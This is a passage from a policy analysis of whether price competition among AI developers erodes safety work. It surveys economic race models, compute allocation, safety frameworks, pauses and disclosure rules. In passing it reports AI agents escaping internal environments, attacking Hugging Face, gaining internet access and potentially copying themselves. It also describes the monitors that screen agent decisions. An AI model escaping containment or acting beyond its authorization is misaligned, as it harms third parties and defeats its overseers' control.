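α × v(N − 1) / (N(N + v)) ≤ percentage fall in the chance of survival from loosening limits by 1 percent

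With α = 10 and v = 0.1, the left side is 0.24 for two players and 0.09 for ten. Two players therefore keep strengthening the technology until another 1 percent would cut the chance of survival by 0.24 percent. Ten players stop earlier, when it would cut that chance by 0.09 percent, because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to change who wins when there are many players. By this formula, two competitors are the worst case, as Polborn describes them, only if players value winning less than they fear the catastrophe. If v is above 1, adding a third player leads players to take more risk.

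The two models give different results because a new competitor takes resources from the others in one, but only lowers everyone's chance of winning in the other. The number of developers alone therefore doesn't predict how safe they will be. The results are more consistent on the effect of a more decisive lead. In Polborn's model, players abandon all restraint if α is high enough, even when the prize is tiny compared with the catastrophe. Emery and colleagues likewise find that more decisive races are generally more dangerous.

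### Releasing too early or too late

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that must decide when to release an AI system that may be unsafe. A firm can release it in the first of two periods and learn from experience whether it is safe, or spend that period testing it. Tests may miss a danger, but they never find a safe system unsafe.

A safe system earns a lone seller a profit of 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs it L in liability. If u is the chance that a system is unsafe, a firm that sells alone in the first period can expect to earn, in that period,

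E = (1 − u) − uL

The interesting case is when E is negative, because the firms would then lose money at first by releasing early. What could still tempt them is the first-mover advantage. A firm that releases a safe system early keeps a share k of the market, more than half, when its rival arrives. If tests are perfect and both periods count equally, the expected gain from being early is

G = chance that both systems are safe × (k − 1/2)

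If G is larger than the expected loss, each firm releases early whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Two firms that release together share the loss, so if G is between half the expected loss and all of it, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to, out of fear of missing out. If G is less than half the expected loss, both wait.

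If two systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, the chance that they are unsafe is 55 percent, and the liability is 1, then the expected loss is 0.10.

| Early firm's market share (k) | Gain from being early (G) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.135 | Both release early |
| 70% | 0.090 | Both release early or both wait, depending on what each expects |
| 60% | 0.045 | Both wait |

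The race is worse when the firms use similar technology. A firm gains from being early only if a rival enters later with a safe product, and that is more likely when both use the same methods. If the two systems' risks were independent, the chance that both were safe would fall from 45 to about 20 percent. At a market share of 80 percent, G would then be only about 0.06, and the firms might wait.

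Choi and colleagues leave price competition out of their main model, but it is easy to add to the example. Suppose an early firm keeps 80 percent of the market, and competition on price halves total profit whenever both firms are selling:

| What the two firms do in the first period | Profit without price competition | Profit with price competition |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.225 each | 0.113 each |
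| One releases early | 0.260 for it, 0.090 for the other | 0.080 for it, 0.045 for the other |
| Both release early | 0.175 each | −0.050 each |

In a model with two firms and no price competition, each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and earn less than if they had both waited. Price competition makes waiting the more profitable choice whatever the rival does, so the firms stop racing. Thinner margins make them more careful because the market they are racing to capture is worth less.

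That result reverses if an early release protects a firm from the price war because customers who have already adopted its product are locked in and keep paying full price. Releasing alone is then still worth 0.260, but waiting together is worth only 0.113, so one of the firms releases early.

Choi and colleagues suggest several reasons why they might be:

- Users' corrections and requests help a developer improve its model, which attracts more users.
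- A developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster.
- Assistants learn a customer's habits and become part of its routines, so switching is costly.
- Training a leading model costs so much that the market may support only a few developers.

Customers can switch models easily, and market shares shifted quickly in 2026, which suggests that releasing early gives only a modest advantage in ordinary sales. If an early release secured only 55 percent of the market, G would be about 0.02 in the example and both firms would wait. But the advantage from using a model to build its successor might not show up in market shares until that advantage was very large. RAND, a research organisation, contrasts the view that rivals eventually imitate any leader with the view that AGI could let a leader stay ahead permanently.

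Competition can also delay releases. If the two systems have the same flaws and tests are unreliable, each firm would like the other to release first and reveal whether the system is safe. Suppose the chance of an unsafe system is 60 percent, tests catch three-quarters of unsafe systems, and the early firm keeps only 55 percent of the market. Each firm would earn 0.10 if both released early and 0.07 if both waited. But if only one released early, it would earn 0.02, while the other would learn from its experience and earn 0.18. Each firm therefore earns more by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait.

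This is too late only from the firms' point of view. Choi and colleagues find that if an unsafe system would greatly harm society, society is better off when neither firm releases early, unless the future counts for much more than the present.

A firm without rivals can release too early as well. It pays only the liability L, while society bears the whole harm D. It also ignores the benefit C that customers get beyond what they pay. It is too willing to release when

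D / L > 1 + C

With a harm of 50, a liability of 5 and a benefit to customers of 3, the left side is 10 and the right side is 4, so this firm would release systems that society would be better off without, even though it has no rival to race.

The model is least convincing for the worst harms. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period and prevent any further damage. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it may be unable to recall an agent that has copied itself elsewhere, or instructions for making a weapon. Danger can also begin before release, as the escapes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal environments showed.

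### Companies that build products on someone else's model

The race models treat safety as something that slows a firm down. In Tsoy's model, where several companies build competing products on one provider's language model, safety helps a firm compete. Accidents cost these companies money, so a company that collects more data for safety training has lower costs. In the simplest case, it aims for

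safety data = √(cost of accidents × A / price of data)

Here A is how much the company's profit rises when its cost per sale falls. Lower costs let a company take sales from its rivals, and it doesn't care what they lose. If the companies made the decision together, they would count those losses, so A would be smaller. Tsoy's formulas put the ratio between the two values of A at

(2 + g(m − 2)) / (2 − g)

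where m is the number of companies and g, between 0 and 1, is how closely their products resemble each other. The ratio is above 1 whenever companies compete, which is why they invest more than would maximise their industry's profit.

More competition doesn't necessarily mean more safety. The table shows the amount of safety data behind each company's product when g is 0.5, scaled so that the amount with two competing companies is 100. It assumes that the companies add their own data to whatever the provider has collected.

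| Number of companies | Amount they choose when competing | Amount that maximises industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

As more companies enter the market, each invests less, but its investment exceeds the joint optimum by more. Each company invests less because it has fewer sales, so it gains less from lowering its cost per sale. As products become more alike, investment first falls and then rises. With two companies, it is lowest when g is two-thirds. Competition can therefore lead to more safety than the joint optimum but less than a market with fewer companies would produce.

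The provider isn't paid the full value of its safety work. Every company that uses the model benefits when the provider improves it, but the companies bargain over the fee and keep part of the gain. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power, the companies pay by subscription, and quadrupling the provider's data only doubles its usefulness to them. If the companies also collect their own data, the provider collects a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. Having many customers partly offsets this, because each improvement helps them all. With enough customers, the provider may invest so much that the companies add nothing, and total safety rises with the number of companies.

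Tsoy's central model has only one developer, and all the competition is among its customers. This is the model's main weakness for studying whether competition makes AI developers less careful. It also leaves out catastrophic risks.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

For a leading developer in 2026, the scarcest resource is often compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines where a developer could find more of it for safety. The developer's compute has three uses, whose shares add up to one:

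capability research + safety research + serving customers = 1

Gan starts with a developer that devotes 50 percent of its resources to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. With this split, the developer takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts, and there is a 75 percent chance that people lose control of AI along the way. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

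Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which reduces all later risk:

risk per month = risk without that knowledge × e^(−S)

Knowledge gained early is more useful because it protects every month that follows. But extra compute has diminishing returns, and Gan assumes that half of the initial learning needs no dedicated compute. As a result, doubling the share of compute devoted to safety from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

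Taking the compute from customers does not delay new capabilities, but it gives customers less service. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new danger. It also prolongs exposure to the risks at each level of capability and makes customers wait longer for better models. Halving the share of compute used for capability research would extend the 18 months to about 22.

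Gan then supposes that a regulator lets customers lose services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the 18 months. If the developer keeps its shares of compute fixed, it can raise safety research to almost 15 percent and cut the share serving customers to about 35 percent. If it instead does more of the safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent when the initial chance is lower. Allowing cuts to capability research as well reduces the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

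A little more compute can be taken from customers or from research, and which causes the smaller loss depends on what happens to the research compute once the race is over. If customers would then receive more than 63.5 percent of all compute, delaying the end of the race would harm them a lot, so taking compute from them now causes the smaller loss. Below that threshold, slowing research does. The initial split of compute between customers and research also matters. Gan notes that, according to its 2026 accounts, one leading developer devoted at least 73 percent of its compute spending to uses other than serving paying customers. With so much going to research, slowing it would cause the smaller loss even if customers could later use all the compute it released.

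Gan's model contains no prices, but it suggests how thin margins could make safety research cheaper. When a developer moves chips it has already paid for from serving customers to safety research, it gives up the revenue those chips would have earned. If a price war cuts that revenue from $4 to $2 an hour, an hour of safety research costs half as much in lost revenue. But a developer that needs every sale to pay for its compute contracts might still be unable to afford the research.

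The model can't show whether competition reduces safety, because it has only one developer and that developer has no aims of its own. The regulator decides how to use the compute and can enforce the decision. The model represents a rival only as a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The delay never exceeds 5.5 months in the main results, so the rule does not affect them. If a rival were one month behind, the developer could not halve the share of compute it uses for research without losing the lead. It could still take compute from customers, but in a price war it would be more likely to lose them as a result.

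### What each model predicts

| Model | Less safety when | As much safety or more when |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Rivals are close in capability and dread losing | One team is far ahead |
| Polborn | A small lead decides who wins | A lead matters little; if players fear catastrophe more than they value winning, also when there are more of them |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More firms share the same resources, or a few firms each have less to spend | Fewer firms share the resources, or many firms each have less to spend |
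| Choi and colleagues | The gain from being early exceeds the expected loss from early release | The gain from being early is small; in the example above, also when price competition shrinks it for both firms |
| Tsoy, ordinary accidents only | More companies share the market and each sells less, or the provider keeps little of what its safety work is worth | Safer companies can take sales from rivals, or the provider's work helps many customers at once |
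| Gan, one developer | No prediction about competition, though a close rival would make it harder to slow research | A regulator moves compute from customers or capability research to safety |

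## What AI developers spend on safety and how it responds to rivals

AI developers have published very few figures on their safety spending. The two most useful, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, date from the summer of 2026. Both cover compute but not money, staff or delay.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic found that about 6 percent of the research compute it used between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Among research that AI models carried out themselves, the share was about 12 percent.

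The definition of safety research excludes work that makes a model both safer and more capable, and the compute for safety classifiers, which screen requests and answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic therefore considers the estimate conservative. It also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so its share of compute doesn't measure its share of effort. For example, a researcher can spend a month working out how an attacker might misuse a model while using almost no compute.

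Safety research takes a smaller share of Anthropic's total compute, because the company also needs chips to serve customers. In the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving customers. If the same was true in the third quarter, when it spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, safety research used about $430 million of compute, equal to 2.5 percent of revenue. This is a rough estimate, because it applies one week's share to a whole quarter. It is about what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023. The analyst Josh You puts that figure at $433 million in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Safety's share of compute could have fallen sharply since 2023 even as the amount spent on it grew many times over.

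Figures from a single week can also be unrepresentative, because renting extra chips for a large training run lowers the share that goes to safety, even if safety researchers have as much as before.

### Why OpenAI's 20 percent isn't comparable

In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute that work uses. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company doesn't plan to bill customers for the extra compute.

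| | Anthropic's 6 percent | OpenAI's 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Safety research | Monitoring |
| What it is a percentage of | All compute for AI research and development | Compute for the monitored work only |
| What it leaves out | Safety classifiers, and work that also improves capabilities | Safety research, and all other safeguards |
| Period | One week in July 2026 | No fixed period |

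Monitoring uses another 2 percent of OpenAI's total compute if the monitored work takes up a tenth of it, and another 10 percent if the work takes up half. Neither figure would show whether OpenAI does more or less than Anthropic, because OpenAI also does safety research and Anthropic also monitors its agents. According to IT之家, Anthropic's system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, but the 6 percent doesn't include this monitoring.

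Each company has given only one figure, which isn't enough to tell whether its safety work grew or shrank as prices fell. Anthropic made its measurement ten days before OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent. A second measurement from the autumn would be far more informative than the first alone, although Anthropic describes its method as a prototype.

### OpenAI's promise of 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new team called Superalignment, to be used over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than humans.

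In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the computing power it had been promised and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI had billions of dollars from Microsoft at the time, so a shortage of money is an unlikely explanation for the refusals.

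Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised compute would have become a smaller share of its total, because the amount was fixed. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, according to Josh You. At that rate, a fixed amount that starts at 20 percent of the total falls to about 2 percent in two years.

### Competing for the same chips

The Superalignment team's experience suggests that a developer with plenty of cash can still give safety work too little compute. Safety research, training and serving paying customers all require the same chips, and a price war can increase the number needed to serve customers.

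Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 30,000 to serve customers, 66,000 for research to improve its models and 4,000 for safety research. It then halves its prices, and customers respond by using twice as many tokens. Better software lets each chip produce a third more tokens, so serving customers now takes 45,000 chips. If both kinds of research shrink in proportion, safety research keeps about 3,100 chips. If managers protect the research to improve models because a rival is close behind, safety research may lose all its chips.

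This developer's safety research has shrunk by at least a fifth, but its accounts don't show the cut because its revenue, chip spending and operating margin are unchanged.

A price cut could also increase safety research, because the developer then gives up less revenue when it moves chips from customers to that research. The net effect depends on how much more customers use when prices fall.

A developer can also rent more chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A shortage therefore mainly raises the price a company pays for chips rather than capping how many it can get. Anthropic paid that higher price when it bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI expects that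 the leading developers may use a much larger share of the world's chips within a few years, which would make it harder to add chips for safety without taking them from other uses.

### Safety frameworks that refer to competitors

Some safety frameworks mention rivals, which is more direct evidence that rivals affect safety. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, examined the frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, openly or by implication, to *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what competitors' models already create.

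| Developer | First framework | Wording in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government | May lower its safeguards if another developer has passed a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI | In 2023, nothing about competitors | May adjust its safeguards if a rival's highly capable model lacks comparable ones and the change wouldn't meaningfully raise overall risk |
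| Google DeepMind | In 2024, nothing about competitors | May adjust security if its model is no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | In 2025, set thresholds by whether its model would "uniquely enable" a threat | Same |
| Microsoft | In 2025, compared its models with available tools, including open-weight models | Same |
| Amazon | In 2025, asked whether a model adds materially to existing public research and tools | Same |

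Anthropic broadened the clause that lets it weaken safeguards in October 2024, and OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September.

The clauses are based on the argument that a safeguard achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. Williams and colleagues think this argument can be reasonable but often isn't. A company that uses it has to know how capable the rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. Developers struggle to judge either of these even for their own models, and rivals keep some of their safeguards secret.

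The argument also fails for harms that grow with the number of users. If one chatbot gives dangerous advice to one troubled user in 10,000 and has 10 million troubled users, it harms 1,000 people. If a second chatbot drops its safeguards to match and has as many troubled users, it harms another 1,000. Even for misuse, two models with different strengths can be more dangerous together than either alone.

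Safety standards could also decline gradually. If a developer considers a 5 percent increase in total risk too small to matter, and developers make ten such changes in turn, total risk rises by 63 percent. Polborn's model predicts a similar decline, in which each player loosens its limits to match the loosest player's.

A clause that permits weaker safeguards isn't evidence that any company has weakened them. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival that prompted it. Anthropic said that it would also press for regulation to reduce total risk. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies worry about falling behind commercially, but they note that the companies don't say so in any of the frameworks. Whether the clauses apply depends on what rivals' models can do and how well rivals protect those models, so a price war that changed neither wouldn't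 trigger the clauses.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework used to include a promise to stop building models if the company came to believe that it couldn't control them, as Sarah Myers West describes it in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework with one that no longer contained an unconditional promise to stop. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that promises by one company made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

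This is the clearest case of a developer lowering a written standard because of its rivals, and Anthropic stated that motive itself. But the old promise was weaker than the news coverage implied, since the clause of October 2024 already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival did without them. Anthropic also kept a promise to delay development if it was ahead of its rivals and judged the risk of catastrophe significant.

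Anthropic also kept investing in safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a system that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached the goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but the goal had a target date and a defined comparison, so missing it would have been embarrassing.

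Thin margins probably didn't cause the change. Anthropic made it months before the summer's price cuts, while its gross margin was rising steeply. To explain it, Kaplan cited how fast rivals were advancing.

Rivals can also raise one another's standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that other companies had followed Anthropic's original framework within a few months. Developers might copy lower standards just as readily, and the top four in the AI Safety Index have all retreated from commitments to pause.

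Anthropic soon gave an indication of what it might do without a strict rule. On 10 November it told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build, and didn't think its newest released model had met the threshold. Twenty days later, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main reasons were to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended).

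Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. These steps slow Anthropic down, but it chose them voluntarily and could reverse them if a rival pulled ahead.

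### Reports of shorter testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on new models from months to days. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 in 2023, but some had less than a week for a later model, o3. People involved blamed the pressure to release quickly. METR, an outside organisation that evaluated o3, also wrote that it had done its evaluation in a relatively short time.

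OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. If software can do in two days what used to take ten people a month, a shorter test may be just as thorough, although some problems take time to find however many computers a tester has. Dates alone therefore can't show whether the shorter tests were less thorough. GPT-4's long test also came before OpenAI had close rivals, so these two models don't show whether a thinner profit margin would have shortened the tests further.

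### Safeguards added during the price war

OpenAI cut Luna's price on 30 July 2026 and discounted Sol on 21 August. Between those dates, it announced the new monitoring system and a two-week pause in some of its training. These were its most visible changes to safety work that summer, and they suggest that thin margins don't quickly reduce such work.

Constantin reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error, on the newest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and have testers attack them. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and ran smaller ones to test its safeguards. Anthropic, its closest rival, said it saw no need to slow down, so OpenAI wasn't matching a competitor's slowdown.

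Two events led to the pause. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and on 7 August Astra, a model OpenAI hadn't yet released, produced strong test results. OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Having just caused a public security breach, OpenAI had strong reasons to spend more on monitoring, regardless of its earnings. It might have spent even more with higher margins, but the episode doesn't show whether it would have.

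A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Customers would barely have noticed, because OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on the third day of the pause and GPT-6.1 Sol on the tenth, all at low prices. A developer can evidently keep up a price war while slowing its research for eleven days, but a longer pause would eventually leave it with nothing new to sell.

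Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on the same day as GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic said the model cost customers about 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. It launched the model with the cyber, biological and AI-development safeguards it had previously reserved for Fable 5.1. Nolan also reports that Anthropic called its alignment testing the most rigorous it had done. The same safeguard cost is a larger share of a cheaper model's price. If screening a million output tokens costs 50 cents, that is 1 percent of Fable 5.1's $50 price but 2.5 percent of Opus 5.5's $20 price.

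The cheaper model therefore didn't get weaker protection. But Anthropic says Opus 5.5 performs as well as Fable 5.1, so the two models may have needed similar safeguards because they posed similar dangers. A better test would be a model whose price fell while its abilities stayed the same, such as Luna in July. Outsiders could have made that comparison if OpenAI had published how much it spent on Luna's safeguards before and after the price cut.

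In October, Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, gave up some performance by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Anyone can remove a filter from an open-weight model, so leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that can still work after the model is published.

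Moonshot did this in the part of the market where price competition is strongest. It may have lost little revenue, though, because the new model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which scored 33 percent, and few ordinary customers buy a model for hacking. Moonshot may also have wanted to avoid trouble with governments.

### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026, the leaders of the two main rivals said publicly that they should slow down. Amodei (2026) argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could act together against targets nobody had given them. He feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

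His plan has three steps. Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took the first step alone, as *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the day the essay appeared. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the plan.

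More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting.

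The signatories know their companies from the inside, so the petition is useful evidence that developers feel pressure to hurry, but weaker evidence that no company can slow down at all. Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company wouldn't limit the pace of frontier development on its own, and a month later Anthropic announced its six-week delay. A company can apparently delay for a while, though probably not indefinitely.

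Critics suspect commercial motives behind Anthropic's call for a slowdown. An analysis from Fudan University notes that outside observers linked the call to the company's stock market listing and valuation. Warning about the power of a product also advertises it. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites critics who expect the financial rewards of speed to outweigh safety, whatever the companies propose.

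Leading developers would also profit from an agreed slowdown, which could raise their margins even if it didn't cover prices. In September, the newest models kept their price premium for only about a month before a cheaper model caught up. If developers released new models half as often, each premium might last longer, and they could spend less on training. Newcomers might also find it harder to catch up if the limits applied to them.

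AI developers would benefit from a slowdown even if the danger were real. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two firms in a race both earn more if both wait, and the public is safer too. Self-interest is a reason to check what a slowdown would restrict and who would verify it. Amodei acknowledged the benefit, saying that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The calls for a slowdown didn't stop either company from competing, and both launched cheaper models ten days after his essay.

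Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic told investors its business would lose to rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI, although Amodei wants to limit that process by law. The critics can take this as proof that the company will keep racing, and Amodei as proof that a single company can't be expected to stop.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but says that developers' competition for researchers works against it. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Amodei says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices.

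Safety work could plausibly help a developer recruit researchers, because they can judge work that customers never see. Developers would then have a reason to invest in hidden safeguards even if no buyer cared. The evidence so far is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, and he objects that Anthropic is racing to build more powerful AI in order to lead by example. Developers also gain a recruiting advantage only from the practices that researchers value, and a developer short of money may find it harder to pay those researchers.

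### Data that would isolate the effect of margins

None of these cases isolates the effect of thinner margins. OpenAI's price cuts came within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and the US government had been watching new models closely since April, when Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. Anthropic changed its framework when margins were improving. The competitor clauses and the reports of shorter testing concern rivals' abilities and speed. The cases are better evidence that rivals' conduct affects what developers promise than that it affects what they spend.

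Regular figures would help. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each developer log its use of compute and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. Their illustration looks like this:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results reused in training | 2% |
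| Idle chips | 7% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Research that doesn't improve capabilities | 4% |

Compute is a sensible thing to measure. Anthropic considers it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company also plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

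Dean and Larsen designed their system to verify a slowdown, so it measures capability research better than safety research. Its category for research that doesn't improve capabilities includes more than safety work, and safety research that does improve them is counted as capability research. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6 percentage points of all compute, the error could exceed the whole 4 percent. Developers would also have to report safety staff, payments to outside testers, days of delay and the price-cost margin on each model.

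Researchers would then need a change in margins unrelated to safety. DeepSeek's release of V4 Flash in April 2026 comes close, because it put more pressure on the prices of small models than on those of flagships. If developers had afterwards cut testing time by 30 percent for small models and 5 percent for flagships, the 25-point difference would be an estimate of the effect of that pressure. The estimate would be too low if cuts to shared safety staff had also reduced flagship testing, and wrong if small models had come to need less testing for some other reason.

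A jump in the price of short-term compute would also let researchers test whether lower profits reduce safety spending. It would reduce profits at developers that rent chips by the month and hardly affect those with long contracts, much as Medicare's 1997 cuts hit some hospitals harder than others. But higher chip prices also make safety research more expensive, so the researchers would have to look at spending that needs few chips, such as payments to outside testers. They could also compare developers that depend on AI revenue with Google and Meta, which can draw on advertising profits. If lower profits do reduce safety spending, it should fall less at Google and Meta during a price war.

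Five developers that reported every quarter would provide only 20 observations a year, and one serious incident could change spending at all five. Researchers might also have to wait a long time to see an effect. Death rates fell more slowly at hospitals with large Medicare cuts, but the difference appeared only several years after the cuts became law. An AI developer replaces its models many times in that period.

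## Rules that change how competition affects safety

Competition did less harm to hospital care where a regulator fixed the price or buyers could see the quality. Governments could try to create those conditions for AI developers. They could also set standards that every developer has to meet, make developers pay for the harm they cause, or let them compete less. Customers already push developers to fix faults they can see, so a rule adds most when it improves safety work that customers can't see. The rule also has to keep working when profit margins are thin.

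### Fixed prices

A fixed price above cost protects hospitals' margins and leaves them to compete on quality. A price floor would protect AI developers' margins in a similar way. If serving a million tokens costs $2 and no developer may charge less than $4, competition can't push the margin below $2.

Choosing a price floor would be hard because AI prices and costs change much faster than the cost of a hip replacement. If a regulator had set the floor at Luna's June 2026 price, customers at the end of July would have been paying five times what OpenAI was willing to accept.

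A price floor also wouldn't direct competition toward safety. Until 1978, the US government controlled air fares, and airlines competed by offering more frequent flights and better meals. AI developers with a guaranteed margin would probably compete on speed and ability, which customers notice. A profit-seeking developer would still leave out a safeguard against weapons misuse that customers can't see. The floor could also intensify the race to release first, because each customer gained by releasing early would bring in more profit. It would lead to more of these hidden safeguards mainly at developers that want to build them but lack the money.

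Enforcement would be difficult too. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model without buying tokens from a seller, and Google and Meta can include models in other products without charging separately for them.

Neither the American state laws on frontier AI nor the EU's AI Act sets prices. The closest thing to a price floor is the American antitrust rule against predatory pricing. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Brooke Group* decision, a low price is illegal only if it is below cost and the seller is likely to recover its losses later. A developer with a thin but positive margin can therefore cut its price further under this rule.

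### Report cards for surgeons

In 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. It added rates for individual surgeons after the newspaper *Newsday* won a lawsuit. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan and colleagues, 1994) reported that the adjusted death rate fell from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992. The unadjusted rate fell less, from 3.52 to 2.78 percent. Critics suspected that the adjusted rate fell more partly because hospitals were recording more illnesses.

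Surgeons can also improve their scores by avoiding patients who are likely to die. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which published report cards, with patients in other states. After publication, surgeons operated on healthier patients, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. In a survey by Burack and colleagues (1999), 62 percent of New York heart surgeons said they had refused at least one high-risk patient in the previous year, mainly because of public reporting.

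Not every study found this harm. Peterson and colleagues (1998) found no sign that elderly New Yorkers had lost access to bypass surgery, and their death rate fell faster than the national rate. The evidence of avoidance is still fairly strong, because surgeons admitted to it and the comparison between states also showed it.

An AI developer can choose what to test. If finding a dangerous ability means adding costly safeguards or delaying a release, a developer under competitive pressure has a reason not to search very hard. A published safety score could strengthen that reason.

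Report cards can work even when buyers ignore them. Jha and Epstein (2006) found that New York hospitals with good scores did not gain market share, although surgeons with the worst scores became more likely to stop practising. In Pennsylvania, Kolstad (2013) estimated that surgeons' own motivation to do well compared with their peers had about four times the effect of the profit motive. Professional pride doesn't depend on profit margins, so publishing safety results could still motivate AI researchers during a price war, although it couldn't pay for the computers they need.

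### Disclosure laws for AI

California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish their safety frameworks:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
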